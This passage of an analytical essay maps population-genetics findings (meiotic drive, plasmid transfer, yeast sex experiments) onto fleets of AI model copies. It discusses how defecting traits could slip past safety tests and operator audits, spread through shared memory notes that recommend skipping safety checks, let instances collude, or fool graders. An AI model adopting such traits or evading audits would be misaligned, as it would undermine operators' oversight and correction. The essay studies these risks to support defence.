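Exchange can also bring together two traits that cause defection only in combination, long before any lineage would acquire both on its own. Suppose that in a population of a thousand, 100 instances have A, another 100 have B, and none has both, so none defects. After one generation of free exchange, about five instances have both traits, and the number soon approaches ten. Without exchange, the pair appears only when an instance with one trait independently develops the other. If the chance of that is one in 100,000 per instance per generation, the first pair takes about 500 generations to appear.

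The initial frequencies matter a lot here. If only one instance has A and only one has B, free exchange has about a one in 2,000 chance of producing a pair in the first generation, and will probably break it up soon afterwards. *Recombination and peak jumping* describes the contrast as combining "rare and rare" or "abundant and abundant". Its example is a population divided into groups, where some groups have settled on one half of a good combination and some on the other. A little migration between the groups then lets recombination put the halves together, which would take very long without recombination.

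An operator with two separately trained groups of instances might be in the same position. Each group could pass every safety test for years because all its members lack the missing part. Tests of the groups before they are joined would reveal nothing about the combination, so the operator would have to test the instances that exchange produces. (Experimenters have already merged pairs of safe language models into unsafe ones.)

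### Recombination as a defence against meiotic drive

Biology's most detailed evidence on exchange and harmful combinations comes from meiotic drive. Most animals and plants have two versions of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, normally gives each version a 50% chance of entering any given egg or sperm. A meiotic driver enters more than half of them, often harming the organism. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, by Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, describes the t-haplotype in house mice, which a male with one copy passes to 90–100% of his offspring, even though mice with two copies die or are sterile. The counterpart in AI would be an adapter that more than half of instances inherit when one parent has it and the other has an alternative, for example because it corrupts the alternative's scores.

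Many drivers have two parts. Haig (2010) describes the classical arrangement in *Games in Tetrads*. The Killer version of one gene disables sperm or spores that have the Sensitive version of a second gene, while the Resistant version of that second gene protects its carriers. Killer does not directly benefit the cells that carry it, and it spreads only because it travels with Resistant. Recombination can pair Killer with Sensitive instead, which Presgraves and colleagues call a "suicide" combination because it eliminates itself.

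Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, proposed that this threat helps explain why recombination exists. Their argument concerns genes that increase crossing over, the swapping of segments between paired chromosomes. If such a gene is on a different chromosome from the driver, it doesn't benefit from the biased inheritance, because it is no more likely than any other gene to enter the favoured sperm. But some of its copies end up in offspring harmed by the driver. By separating Killer from Resistant, the gene weakens the drive and leaves more of its own copies in healthy descendants. It therefore spreads without selection between whole populations.

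The defence often fails, though. Haig describes a race between inversions and genes that increase recombination. Inversions are stretches of chromosome that have flipped round and so rarely recombine with the normal version. If an inversion contains both Killer and Resistant, they are inherited as a single unit. Presgraves and colleagues report inversions in drive systems in maize, flies, mice and fungi, including five in the t-haplotype. Other drivers never had separable parts. Each *Spok* gene of the fungus *Podospora* produces both a toxin that reaches every spore and an antidote that stays in the spores with the gene. In AI copies, a recognition habit and a favouring habit in the same adapter would likewise stay together in any exchange that moves whole adapters.

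Brandvain and Coop (2011), in *Scrambling eggs*, modelled drive in female meiosis, in which only one of four products becomes an egg. They found that genes unlinked to the driver spread if they change recombination in a way that weakens drive, while genes tightly linked to the driver can spread if they change it in a way that strengthens drive. More recombination hinders a driver that acts at the first of the two meiotic divisions but helps one that acts at the second. The spread can be slow. In one example, a gene that raises recombination in females takes about 11,400 generations to go from 0.1% to 95% of the population.

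In Haig's own later model, by contrast, unlinked genes spread when they make drive more effective. Brandvain and Coop attribute the disagreement to a difference in which individuals the driver harms. In their model it reduces the survival of those that inherit it, while in Haig's it reduces the mother's fertility, and a change in recombination can limit that damage while helping the driver. The 1991 argument therefore holds for drivers that need two linked parts, but genes don't always evolve to use recombination against drive.

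AI operators can set the exchange rate directly instead of waiting for it to evolve. The result for linked genes matters if instances can influence their own exchange, for example by choosing whose adapters to install. A defecting trait that also made its carriers refuse outside adapters could spread because its parts would stay together.

Recombination also affects suppressors, genes that restore the fair 50% chance. Biologists often credit fair inheritance to the "parliament of genes", the large majority that are unlinked to any given driver and are only harmed by it. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, tested this idea by simulating populations of 10,000 and calculating how likely a new suppressor is to establish itself at different distances from the driver. In the main example, the driver gets into 52.5% of eggs and sperm instead of 50%, and having two copies reduces fitness by 10%.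 Veller's formulas give a suppressor right beside the driver's location about a 2.5% chance of establishing itself, and an unlinked one about 0.25%. The linked suppressor does better because, if it starts out next to the healthier, non-driving version, it stays with it.

Exchange that breaks up drive systems can therefore also separate a suppressor from the genes that help it spread. Unlinked genes may still supply most suppressors because there are so many more of them. In Veller's simplest case, with no crossing over and equal chromosomes, they supply most suppressors of a driver of this strength when the species has more than 11 pairs of chromosomes, and a stronger driver lowers that number. Linked genes regain an advantage when suppressors reduce fitness. In the same example, a suppressor that reduces fitness by 1% can still spread if it is tightly linked but not if it is unlinked. Some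 drivers seem to have escaped suppression. Presgraves and colleagues note that researchers know of no suppressor for the mouse t-haplotype, although it appears to be ancient.

### Whether weight merging can do the same job

A stronger claim, made in discussions of AI safety, is that recombination is biology's main alignment mechanism. Recombination gives a gene new partners every generation, so a gene that did well only with particular partners would soon lose them. A gene that improves the whole organism does well with almost any partners, so fair shuffling favours it. Further evidence is that asexual plants and animals are mostly recent offshoots of sexual ones, which suggests that lineages that give up shuffling don't last. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce error, has no direct counterpart to recombination. It revises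 one set of weights, and components that develop together stay together. A group of components that protected one another from revision might therefore persist much as a driver does.

The central step is right for alliances that depend on linkage, since it restates the (1 + s)(1 − r) condition in words. The history of asexual lineages is weaker evidence, because Muller's ratchet and slow adaptation would make them die out sooner even without drive. Shuffling also aligns parts only with whatever gets their carriers copied. For a gene, that is the organism's reproduction, but for a part of an AI system it can include skill at fooling graders.

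Merging models by plain weight averaging only partly fills the gap in gradient descent. As a rough model, suppose a pair's effect is proportional to the strength of A multiplied by the strength of B. If one of ten merged models has both traits at full strength, the average has each at a tenth, and the pair's effect falls to a hundredth. Averaging therefore dilutes a rare pair more than a rare single trait. But if five of the models have only A and the other five have only B, the average has each trait at half strength and the pair's effect at a quarter. Every instance made from the merge then has the pair, whereas shuffling would give the pair to about a quarter of the instances and leave another quarter with neither trait. Averaging thus removes differences that selection could act on. Real networks may not follow the multiplication rule, for the reason Gilestro gave about averaged behaviour.

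A merge that takes each adapter or block of layers whole from a randomly chosen parent is much closer to recombination. It gives r = 0.5 for parts in different blocks if the merged model still works, which it may not if the parents' internal conventions conflict. It does not separate parts in the same block, or parts that every parent inherited from a common base model. The choice of blocks must also be fair. An operator who picks the better-scoring version of each block favors any block that can distort the scores.

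One such merge is a single round of shuffling, so it leaves half of the original association. Ten rounds would leave about a thousandth if nothing happened in between. But the operator would normally train the models further between merges, and gradient descent adjusts all the unfrozen blocks together. If the two parts raise the training score only when they occur together, that training can rebuild the pair in any model that still has traces of both.

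## Theory: traits that copy themselves through contact

Contact can give a trait to an instance that already exists. Bacteria do this with plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the chromosome that holds most of a cell's genes. A cell with a plasmid attaches itself to another cell, copies the plasmid and passes the copy across, so both cells end up with it. A note that recommends skipping a safety check can spread the habit through a shared memory in much the same way, since its author keeps the habit while readers pick it up. (Researchers have measured this kind of spread in experiments with agents' memories.)

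### Why copying and contact add up

The transfer rate, β, is the rate at which a carrier passes a trait to non-carriers by contact while the trait is rare. *Fixation probability of mobile genetic elements such as plasmids* (Tazzyman and Bonhoeffer, 2013) found that a new transferable gene spreads to the whole population with a probability of about 2(s + β), where s is the gene's selective advantage. Raising β therefore increases this probability as much as raising s by the same amount. A gene that harms its carrier can take over if β is larger than the harm, even when it isn't linked to a beneficial gene.

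The two terms add because almost all the instances a lone carrier meets lack the trait. On average, the carrier leaves 1 + s copies of itself and converts β other instances. The next generation then has about 1 + s + β carriers, and whether they got the trait by descent or by contact makes no difference to its later spread.

The factor of 2 comes from drift. Write m for s + β, and suppose each carrier gives rise to a random number of new carriers, with an average of 1 + m. If u is the chance that a carrier's line survives, the line dies out only when the lines of all its new carriers do. For randomly scattered (Poisson) numbers, that means

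1 − u = e^(−(1 + m)u)

and when m is small the solution is close to u = 2m.

Suppose a defecting trait has s = −0.01 and β = 0.03, so that a carrier passes it on by contact about three times in a hundred generations. Then m = 0.02, and the trait has about a 4% chance of taking over. Without transfer, its chance in a population of a thousand was about 4 in 100 billion, so a fairly small amount of contact makes a takeover about a billion times more likely.

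The 4% depends on how the operator replaces instances. Billiard, Collet and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of competition and horizontal trait inheritance on invasion, fixation*, trace the factor of 2 to the assumption that the whole population is replaced at once each generation. If individuals die and reproduce one at a time, the chance is about s + β, or 2% here, which is still far higher than 4 in 100 billion. The sum s + β overestimates the chance when transfer is fast compared with births. With a birth rate of 1, their formula is (s + β)/(1 + β), which gives 22% for β = 0.3, while the sum gives 29%.

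If each instance talks to a fixed number of others per generation, β, the average number of instances to which a carrier passes the trait per generation, stays the same however many instances there are. With a shared store, β grows with the population because every instance can read what one carrier writes. If any given instance has a 0.003% chance per generation of picking up the trait from any given carrier, β is 0.03 among a thousand instances and 0.3 among ten thousand. A larger population protects the operator against variants that make their carriers less likely to be copied if those variants spread only by descent, but it makes them more likely to spread if every instance reads a shared store.

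Transfer can also run in both directions. An instance that has picked up "skip the check" may later read "run the check" and switch back. If the two traits spread equally well, neither gains on average, but the switching adds noise. Billiard and colleagues conclude that symmetrical transfer always makes it easier for harmful traits to invade and harder for useful ones. Under their own formula, a harmful trait has no chance in a very large population with or without such transfer, so the benefit to it must arise in smaller populations, where the extra noise acts like a lower effective population size (Ne). If switching is frequent enough to double drift, Ne halves. For a trait with s = −0.01 in a population of a thousand, that raises the chance of fixation from about 4 in 100 billion to about 1 in 2 million.

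### Audits that clean carriers

An operator would presumably look for such a trait and remove it. The following equation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the fraction of instances that carry the trait, and let audits clean carriers at rate c, turning them back into ordinary instances:

dp/dt = (s + β)p(1 − p) − cp

Selection and transfer require both carriers and non-carriers, so their rates are proportional to p(1 − p), while cleaning acts only on carriers, so its rate is proportional to p. When the trait is rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dp/dt ≈ (s + β − c)p, so the trait persists only if s + β exceeds c. In that case, p settles at 1 − c/(s + β), where selection and transfer together balance cleaning.

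With s = −0.01 and β = 0.03 as before, the results are as follows.

| Share of carriers cleaned per generation (c) | Chance that one carrier founds a lasting line | Share of instances with the trait in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 4% | 100% |
| 0.005 | about 3% | 75% |
| 0.01 | about 2% | 50% |
| 0.015 | about 1% | 25% |
| 0.02 or more | practically zero | 0% |

An audit that inspects each instance every 50 generations and catches half the carriers has c = 0.01. It would keep finding and cleaning carriers indefinitely, but half the population would still have the trait. Doubling the audit rate would eliminate the trait, and so would cutting β from 0.03 to 0.02, for example by letting instances read fewer of one another's notes.

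The outcome also depends on how the operator replaces carriers that audits delete. If the replacements are copies of instances picked at random, some will be carriers too, and the loss shrinks from cp to cp(1 − p). The threshold stays the same, but the trait no longer settles at an intermediate level, and at c = 0.01 it spreads to every instance. Replacing carriers with copies from a clean archive avoids this.

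The illustration also leaves out the shared memory store. If the note is still there after an audit has cleaned every instance, the next instance to read it can pick up the trait even though no other instance carries it.

Rankin, Bichsel and Wagner (2010), in *Mobile DNA can drive lineage extinction in prokaryotic populations*, derived an equation of the same form for bacteria. The extra deaths that mobile DNA causes replace −s, and the rate at which cells lose it replaces c. They also express the threshold as a reproductive number, as epidemiologists do for diseases, and the trait can invade when this number is above 1. In the AI example it is β/(c − s), or 1.5 at c = 0.01.

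Both equations use the same s for every carrier. In simulations of competing bacteria, *Variability of plasmid fitness effects contributes to plasmid persistence in bacterial communities* found that a plasmid needs less transfer to persist when the amount it reduces fitness varies from host to host, especially if the average reduction is small. A defecting trait that slows down coding agents but doesn't hinder research agents could likewise survive among the research agents and keep spreading from there.

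The burden of carrying a trait can also change over time. Harrison, Dytham and colleagues (2016) found that plasmids lasted more than 450 generations in every environment they tried, contrary to theoretical predictions. Transfer may not be the reason, because bacteria can also evolve to make a plasmid less of a burden, which moves s towards zero.

### Where contact and reshuffling differ

Reshuffling can expose a costly trait to selection, but it creates no new carriers. Contact does, so a trait that transmits itself gains from exchange even when selection opposes it. An operator who increased exchange to help purge a costly trait would get the opposite result if the trait could travel through the same channel. (Experiments with selfish genetic elements in yeast test a similar effect, with mating as the contact.)

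Often the same channel lets in both parasites and the material for repair. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* proposes that bacteria use incoming DNA to restore genes that mutation has damaged, which stops faults from slowly building up. Closing the channel would keep parasites out but allow those faults to accumulate.

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that no evolving population stays free of parasites for long. In their thought experiment, one part of a molecule encodes the copying machinery, and the other is a short signal that the machinery uses to recognise what to copy. A molecule that loses some of the first part but keeps the signal still gets copied, and faster, because it is shorter. A perfect defence would have to check the whole molecule. That uses resources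 and brings no benefit while there are no parasites, so defences that use fewer resources but let some parasites through replace it. Strong defences also tend to block useful gene transfer.

The first half of this applies fairly well to shared memory. A note can keep being copied after losing its useful content, as long as it keeps whatever gets it retrieved and rewritten, such as a popular keyword or a high rating. The second half is weaker for AI because an operator can keep paying for audits that find nothing, though it is unclear whether operators would do so for years.

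*Migration and horizontal gene transfer divide microbial genomes into multiple niches* describes a prediction that in a closed community, transfer does very little to spread a useful gene compared with the descent of a single lineage. If s is much larger than β, the lineage where the gene arose takes over before the gene has moved very far. This doesn't imply that transfer matters little for a trait with a negative s, because such a trait depends on contact from the start.

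Contact also makes a trait's origin harder to trace. Deangeli Bravo (2026), in *Ancestral lineages under horizontal trait transfer*, models a burden that raises mortality and passes from the more burdened individual to the less burdened one whenever they interact. Tracing the survivors' ancestry back in time tends to lead to individuals with little burden, at least when spontaneous changes in the burden are small. Many carriers in such a population caught the trait rather than inheriting it. If a trait spread this way among AI copies, a record of which instance was copied from which would be a poor guide to its source, and an operator would need a log of what each instance had read.

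### Whether transfer favours cooperation

Defectors that raise one another's scores are cooperating, and biologists have argued for years about whether horizontal transfer encourages cooperation.

The argument in favour starts from Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping spreads if RB > C, where C is the fitness the helper loses, B is the fitness others gain, and R is relatedness, which measures how much more likely than average those others are to share the gene. Relatedness usually comes from common descent, but a plasmid that transfers to a neighbouring cell also makes the two cells related at the plasmid's genes. A gene for helping could therefore spread on a plasmid when the same gene would not spread on the chromosome.

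*Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?* (Scott, West and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a population-genetic model. In its main example, 20 unrelated cells found each patch, so relatedness by descent is 0.05. Helping lowers a cell's fitness by 0.1 and brings a benefit of 1.435, so selection favours it only if R is above about 0.07. Transfer can raise R above that threshold while the plasmid is rare and most neighbours have yet to receive it. As the plasmid spreads, fewer cells are left to convert, and R falls back towards 0.05. Mutant plasmids that have lost the helping gene then outcompete the helping plasmids, since they transfer just as well without the fitness loss from helping.

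Cells sometimes lose their plasmids, which makes room for new transfers and keeps R high. But a high rate of loss also keeps the plasmid rare. Scott and colleagues found that plasmids end up either rare and cooperative or common and uncooperative, so the total cooperation they produce is negligible or low. Cooperation was highest with frequent transfer, moderate loss and few founders per patch.

A rival explanation is that a cooperative plasmid reinfects cells that have stopped cooperating. Scott and colleagues object that uncooperative plasmids infect cells just as fast. They add that infection would spread any trait, such as swimming in circles.

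The evidence from real bacteria mostly fits their model. They cite a comparison of 51 species in which genes for released proteins, which neighbouring cells can probably use, were no more common on plasmids than on chromosomes. They also cite experiments with *Salmonella* in which a plasmid helped a cooperative trait invade, but the trait lasted only when very few cells founded each new population. They claim that transfer has not consistently favoured cooperation, which allows for particular cases where it does.

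The model depends heavily on the fact that two plasmids with the same replication system can't coexist stably in a cell, so a cell that already has one cannot take in a rival. An adapter slot that holds one adapter at a time would work the same way, but a memory store would not, because an instance can hold both a cooperative note and an uncooperative one, and which of them it acts on may depend on the task. For colluding AI copies, the safer inference is that contact solves a rare greenbeard's lack of partners by turning its neighbours into partners, and that this works best at the start of the spread.

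### Traits that destroy their own population

A transferable trait can spread even while it ruins the population it depends on. Rankin and colleagues worked out when this happens. In one of their examples, a bacterial population without mobile DNA holds steady at 250 cells. Its normal growth rate, net of deaths, is 0.25. Mobile DNA then enters the population and raises its carriers' death rate by 0.4. At a transfer rate of β = 0.5, half the cells eventually carry it and the population falls to about 50. At β = 0.7, the share of carriers rises toward 83%, the average extra death rate passes 0.25, and the population dies out, along with the mobile DNA.

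The population can go extinct only if the trait does an intermediate amount of harm to its carriers. If it does too much, it never spreads, and if it does too little, the population survives. When cells could pick up many copies, however, extinction was possible even if each copy did almost no harm.

The outcome also depends on whether contacts become rarer as the population shrinks. If each remaining cell keeps making the same number of contacts, nothing slows the spread. If contacts become rarer, transfer weakens before the last cell dies, although the population can still fall below 1% of its normal size. Billiard and colleagues found a milder version of the same feedback. In one case, a trait that halved its carriers' birth rate spread to the whole population when the contact rate was constant. When contacts depended on density, they calculated that carriers would make up about 57% of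 a population roughly 30% smaller than before.

AI operators usually set the number of instances themselves, so this natural brake may be missing. A fleet with a damaging trait could stay at full size while its output got worse, until the operator shut it down, and even that might not remove the trait. Rankin and colleagues also modelled many separate patches, and mobile DNA persisted when it invaded clean patches faster than it killed off the ones it had already invaded. If contaminated teams of instances close at 10% a year and clean ones at 4%, the trait survives as long as it enters clean teams at more than 6% a year, perhaps through a library of notes that the teams share.

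### The Gossip Paradox

So far β has been fixed, but how freely an instance shares can itself be heritable. In *The Gossip Paradox*, Jamieson-Lane and Blasius (2020) asked whether selection favours sharing. They compared bacteria with a "generous" chromosomal gene, which pass plasmids on freely, to bacteria with a "secretive" one, which rarely do. Both kinds receive plasmids equally well.

In Jamieson-Lane and Blasius's simplest model, 10% of cells are secretive when a useful plasmid appears. If it appears in a generous cell, its benefit soon spreads to everyone, and the generous share rises only from 90% to about 90.4%. If it appears in a secretive cell, that cell's descendants have the benefit largely to themselves for a while, and the secretive share rises from 10% to nearly 40%. Over many such plasmids the secretive gene prevails, but in large populations this can take thousands of rounds,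 and Jamieson-Lane and Blasius think other influences would probably outweigh the effect there.

They then simulated cells on a grid, with secretive cells again making up 10% of the living population. The secretive gene took over in 47 of 100 runs, compared with about 10 expected by chance. (In a control where both kinds shared equally, the figure was 12% in the text and 4% in the table, both compatible with chance.) Changing the environment or letting cells combine several plasmids made little difference. The generous gene did no better than a neutral gene in any version with clear results. It matched a neutral gene when cells were too sparse for transfer to matter, and when cells competed in groups with no transfer between them.

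This is a paradox because real bacteria share plasmids all the time. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius think this means their models lack something, possibly the plasmids' own evolution. *Indirect Fitness Benefits Enable the Spread of Host Genes Promoting Costly Transfer* argues that genes for generous sharing can spread through indirect benefits, but that selection for transfer continues only while some cells still lack the plasmid.

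For AI copies, the paradox matters if operators copy whichever instances outperform their peers. An instance that reads everyone's notes but keeps its own best methods to itself would then have an advantage, and over time the population would share less. That would slow the spread of useful methods and defecting traits alike. A defecting trait that makes its carriers write notes might still spread, because every reader who picks it up becomes a new carrier. Selection could favour both weights that lead instances to share little and notes that lead readers to write them out again. Rewarding whole teams would not fully correct the selection against sharing. In the simulations, competition between groups removed the penalty for sharing but never made sharing an advantage.

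## Laboratory evolution of yeast with and without sex

The theory predicts that exchange helps selection remove a trait that lowers its carriers' fitness, unless the trait can copy itself through the exchange. Biologists have tested both parts in the laboratory, mostly with baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*.

Yeast suits the question because it can reproduce with or without sex. A well-fed cell buds off copies of itself. A starving cell with two sets of chromosomes can instead form four spores, each with a single reshuffled set, and spores of opposite mating types then fuse. Researchers can therefore split one strain between several flasks and put some through regular rounds of sex, while the cells in the others only bud. Yeast can go through about ten generations a day. Researchers can also freeze the ancestors and later compete them against their descendants, which measures s directly.

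For a fair comparison, the flasks must differ only in whether the yeast have sex. Starvation makes this hard to arrange because it imposes its own selection and raises the mutation rate. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, solved this problem by deleting two genes from their asexual strain. Its cells starved and formed spores like the sexual strain's, but each spore was genetically identical to its parent.

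### Following the mutations for 1,000 generations

Earlier experiments had found that yeast adapts faster with sex, but they relied almost entirely on growth measurements. In 2016, Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai published an experiment that tracked the mutations themselves. They founded six sexual and twelve asexual populations, each from a single clone, and kept them at an effective size of about 100,000. The sexual populations went through mating and spore formation every 90 generations, 11 times in about 1,000 generations. By the end, they had gained significantly more fitness than the asexual ones.

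They also sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations. The table gives the share of detected mutations that reached fixation, which they defined as a frequency above 80% at the last sampling.

| Type of mutation | Asexual populations | Sexual populations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 16% |
| Changes a protein | 79% | 22% |
| Silent (leaves the protein unchanged) | 74% | 0% |
| Lies between genes | 78% | 11% |

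Silent mutations seldom matter much to a cell, so they should rarely reach fixation if selection can act on each mutation separately. In the asexual populations, they reached fixation almost as often as mutations that changed a protein, because groups of unrelated mutations in the same lineage rose and fell in frequency together, and each mutation's fate depended on its group. In the sexual populations, most mutations rose or fell independently. Some hitchhiked briefly to a moderate frequency and then stalled or disappeared.

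To find out whether any of the hitchhikers were harmful, McDonald, Rice and Desai crossed evolved clones with their ancestor. This put each mutation into many genetic backgrounds, and the team estimated its average effect on fitness from its change in frequency over the next 70 generations. Some of the mutations fixed in asexual populations were significantly harmful, but none of those fixed in the sexual populations were. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, adds that the sexual populations fixed all the beneficial mutations that the team measured.

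In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*, Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024) measured growth in 70 yeast strains whose ancestors had accumulated mutations while largely shielded from selection. The mutations overwhelmingly slowed growth, mostly by very small amounts. They were frequent enough that harmful mutations carried along with beneficial ones could significantly burden a lineage evolving without sex.

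One round of sex every 90 generations should be about enough to prevent hitchhiking, according to the threshold derived earlier. Two genes on different chromosomes have a 50% chance of separating in each round, so r averages about 0.0056 per generation. If a favoured mutation has an advantage of 5% in a population of 100,000, the threshold s/ln N is about 0.0043, slightly below r. The mutation takes about 230 generations to become common and goes through two or three rounds of sex in that time, after which a harmful mutation on another chromosome remains with it in only 12–25% of lines. The 5% is assumed, but the result fits the brief hitchhiking in the sequence data.

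The sequencing could not track mutations that stayed below about 10% of the population, so a harmful mutation could have persisted in 5% of the cells unnoticed. An operator who checks only a few dozen instances could likewise miss a rare defecting trait.

One mutation, in the gene *MET2*, reached fixation in a sexual population even though it was harmful when the team put it into the ancestor. The same mutation was beneficial in an evolved clone from that population. An operator could make a similar mistake by testing a suspect adapter on an old model and concluding that its s is negative. Four of the sexual populations also evolved a second type of cell that coexisted stably with the original type. Selection kept both types present despite sex, which let other mutations cross between them and spread through the whole population. A defecting trait that does best when it is uncommon might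 also persist despite regular exchange.

### Why different experiments find different benefits

Gray and Goddard grew 24 yeast populations for 300 generations of budding, with 11 rounds of spore formation. Half the populations could have sex. Half of the sexual populations and half of the asexual ones lacked a DNA-repair gene, which raised their mutation rate about tenfold. Gray and Goddard grew each kind in both mild conditions and a hotter, saltier medium.

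In comfortable conditions, fitness did not measurably change in any group, and sex made no difference by the end. The cells were presumably well adapted already, so few new mutations would have been beneficial. Gray and Goddard had expected the higher mutation rate to reduce fitness by at least 1.5%, but they found no reduction. This part of the experiment therefore could not test whether sex helps remove harmful mutations.

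In the stressful medium, the sexual populations ended about 67% fitter than their ancestor, compared with about 6% for the asexual ones. The higher mutation rate made no significant difference to the sexual populations but left the asexual ones less fit than at the normal rate. Gray and Goddard infer that sex had separated beneficial mutations from harmful ones. That is plausible, but they did not sequence the cells, and each treatment had only three populations. They abandoned one of the sexual populations after 75 generations because it kept dying out. Fitness also varied widely between measurements. Only the sexual populations went through a stage with a single set of chromosomes, in which selection can act on harmful mutations that a second, normal copy of the gene would otherwise mask. Some of the benefit may have come from that stage rather than from recombination.

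Scheuerl and Stelzer (2017), in *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, reached a different conclusion about the main benefit of sex, using rotifers instead of yeast. Rotifers are microscopic animals that reproduce mostly without sex but turn to it when crowded. Scheuerl and Stelzer had already adapted some populations to scarce food and others to salty water. They then moved the rotifers to water that was both salty and short of food, and followed them for 60 days, or about 30 asexual generations and three or four sexual ones.

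Populations adapted to only one of the two stresses did not improve significantly. Half-and-half mixtures did, which Scheuerl and Stelzer attribute to recombination between the genes for coping with salt and hunger. Populations assembled from the 83 ancestral clones also improved, partly because the fitter clones displaced the others. The experiment had no mixture that reproduced only asexually, so it could not show how much of the half-and-half mixtures' gain came from the same process.

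Scheuerl and Stelzer suggest that both conclusions could be right if sex mainly combines beneficial genes early in adaptation and mainly clears harmful ones later. The genetic makeup of the starting populations probably matters at least as much. The mixed rotifer populations began with two common sets of useful genes, so a few rounds of sex could produce many good combinations. The yeast populations that McDonald, Rice and Desai studied began as single clones, so they had nothing to combine until mutations arose, and they also acquired harmful ones. Sex still had both effects in the yeast, so the experiments differ mainly in which effect was larger.

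The two separately trained groups of AI instances discussed earlier resemble the rotifer mixtures. A thousand copies of one model are more like the yeast clones, and exchange between them would have little variation to mix until they had diverged.

Other microbial experiments support this reading. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments that start with plenty of genetic variation, concludes that selection acts on existing variants before new mutations matter, and that sex makes adaptation more efficient. McDonald reports that recombination also speeds up adaptation in *E. coli* engineered to pass DNA to one another by contact, and that a high mutation rate increased the effect in one experiment. The benefit depends on the population having several mutations at once. *Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes* describes early experiments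 with the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, in which three or fewer rounds of recombination led to long-term gains in fitness, though the experiments did not identify the genes responsible.

### An allele that raises the mutation rate

Some traits do little for their carriers directly but change how quickly other traits appear. Deleting the repair gene *MSH2* in yeast has this effect. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) used a deletion that raised the mutation rate about 60-fold, so its carriers would acquire beneficial mutations sooner. They tested whether the deletion would hitchhike, meaning spread along with those mutations. It should do so in populations without sex, but sex should separate it from the mutations.

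Raynes and colleagues started each population with the deletion in about half the cells and followed it for 150 generations. The deletion became more common in all ten asexual populations with two sets of chromosomes and came close to fixation in seven. Its average advantage in these populations was about 2.3% per generation. Carriers had no significant advantage over non-carriers at the start, but three carrier clones isolated at generation 180 were about 9% fitter than the original non-carriers. This strongly suggests that the deletion had hitchhiked with new beneficial mutations.

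In the sexual populations, the deletion declined towards loss, as the theory predicts. But it also declined in all ten asexual populations with a single set of chromosomes, where recombination could not have been the cause. Raynes and colleagues estimate that selection against the deletion in the sexual populations was about 7% per generation, enough to explain its decline without recombination. They think most of this selection was indirect. The deletion probably produces many lethal or very harmful mutations that a normal second copy of the mutated gene would mask, and sexual yeast has no second copy during its spore stage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an allele can hitchhike without sex, but it does little to show that recombination stops hitchhiking.

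A comparable trait in an AI instance might be a tendency to rewrite its own stored instructions more often than other instances do. Even if most of these changes were harmful, the tendency could spread along with any useful ones it produced. To find out whether exchange was holding the tendency back, an operator would need a comparison group that went through the same tests and restarts without exchange.

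### Selfish elements that need outcrossing

Some genetic elements spread to new carriers through mating. Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001) studied one such element, VDE, in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*. VDE is a homing gene, which produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome if that chromosome lacks the gene. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, which copies VDE across. VDE has no other obvious effect on the cell.

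Goddard, Greig and Burt followed VDE in six outcrossed populations, where cells mostly mated with unrelated cells, and in six inbred ones. VDE's frequency rose from 21% to 55% in four generations of sex in the outcrossed populations, but didn't change in the inbred ones. The lack of change also showed that VDE altered the rate of budding by less than 1%. Inbreeding stops the spread because carriers mate mainly with carriers, which leaves few chromosomes without VDE for it to convert.

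Their best-fitting model gives a measure of VDE's transfer rate. In that model, 82% of individuals came from outcrossing, and a cell with one copy of VDE passed it to 74% of its spores instead of the usual 50%. If p is the frequency of VDE, the fraction of cells with exactly one copy is about 0.82 × 2p(1 − p), and VDE gains an extra 0.24 of the spores from those cells. Its frequency therefore rises each generation by

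0.82 × 2p(1 − p) × 0.24 ≈ 0.39p(1 − p)

Starting from p = 0.21, this gives 0.28, 0.35, 0.44 and 0.54, close to the observed 55%. The transfer rate β is therefore about 0.39 per round of sex. By the same arithmetic, a rare element like VDE could spread even if it reduced its carriers' offspring between rounds by up to about 28%.

Harrison, MacLean and colleagues, in *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast*, found that sex can also make an existing parasite more harmful. They studied a plasmid that burdens the cell more as its copy number rises. After 22 rounds of sex, the average cell had about 13 more copies than at the start, while in asexual populations the number fell by about 5. An asexual lineage keeps its plasmids, so plasmids that slow its growth also slow their own spread. With sex, they can move into other lineages before the slower growth limits their spread.

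New parasites also appeared in the same study. Mitochondria, the parts of the cell that carry out respiration, have their own DNA, and some became unable to respire. These defective mitochondria spread rapidly through the sexual populations but not the asexual ones. *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?* explains how this can happen. Yeast can inherit mitochondria from both parents, and some defective kinds displace the normal ones in the offspring of a cross, even though cells that can't respire grow more slowly. The closest AI counterpart is probably a shared memory that always keeps one of two conflicting notes, because a note that reliably displaced others could spread without being useful.

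The evidence is less clear for transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Sex lets them enter new lineages but also helps selection remove harmful insertions, and theory does not settle which effect is larger. *Asexual reproduction reduces transposable element load in experimental yeast populations* reanalysed sequences from the experiment by McDonald, Rice and Desai and found that the number of these elements fell over about 1,000 generations without sex but not with it. *Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements* attributes the fall to sequencing that read each part of the genome too few times. It also analyses two other sets of experiments with deeper sequencing, one of which ran for 1,440 generations. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence that these elements depend on sex.

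### Applying the yeast results to AI copies

As in the theory, sex helped selection favour any trait that raised the copying rate. Among AI copies, this could include a defecting trait that impresses graders.

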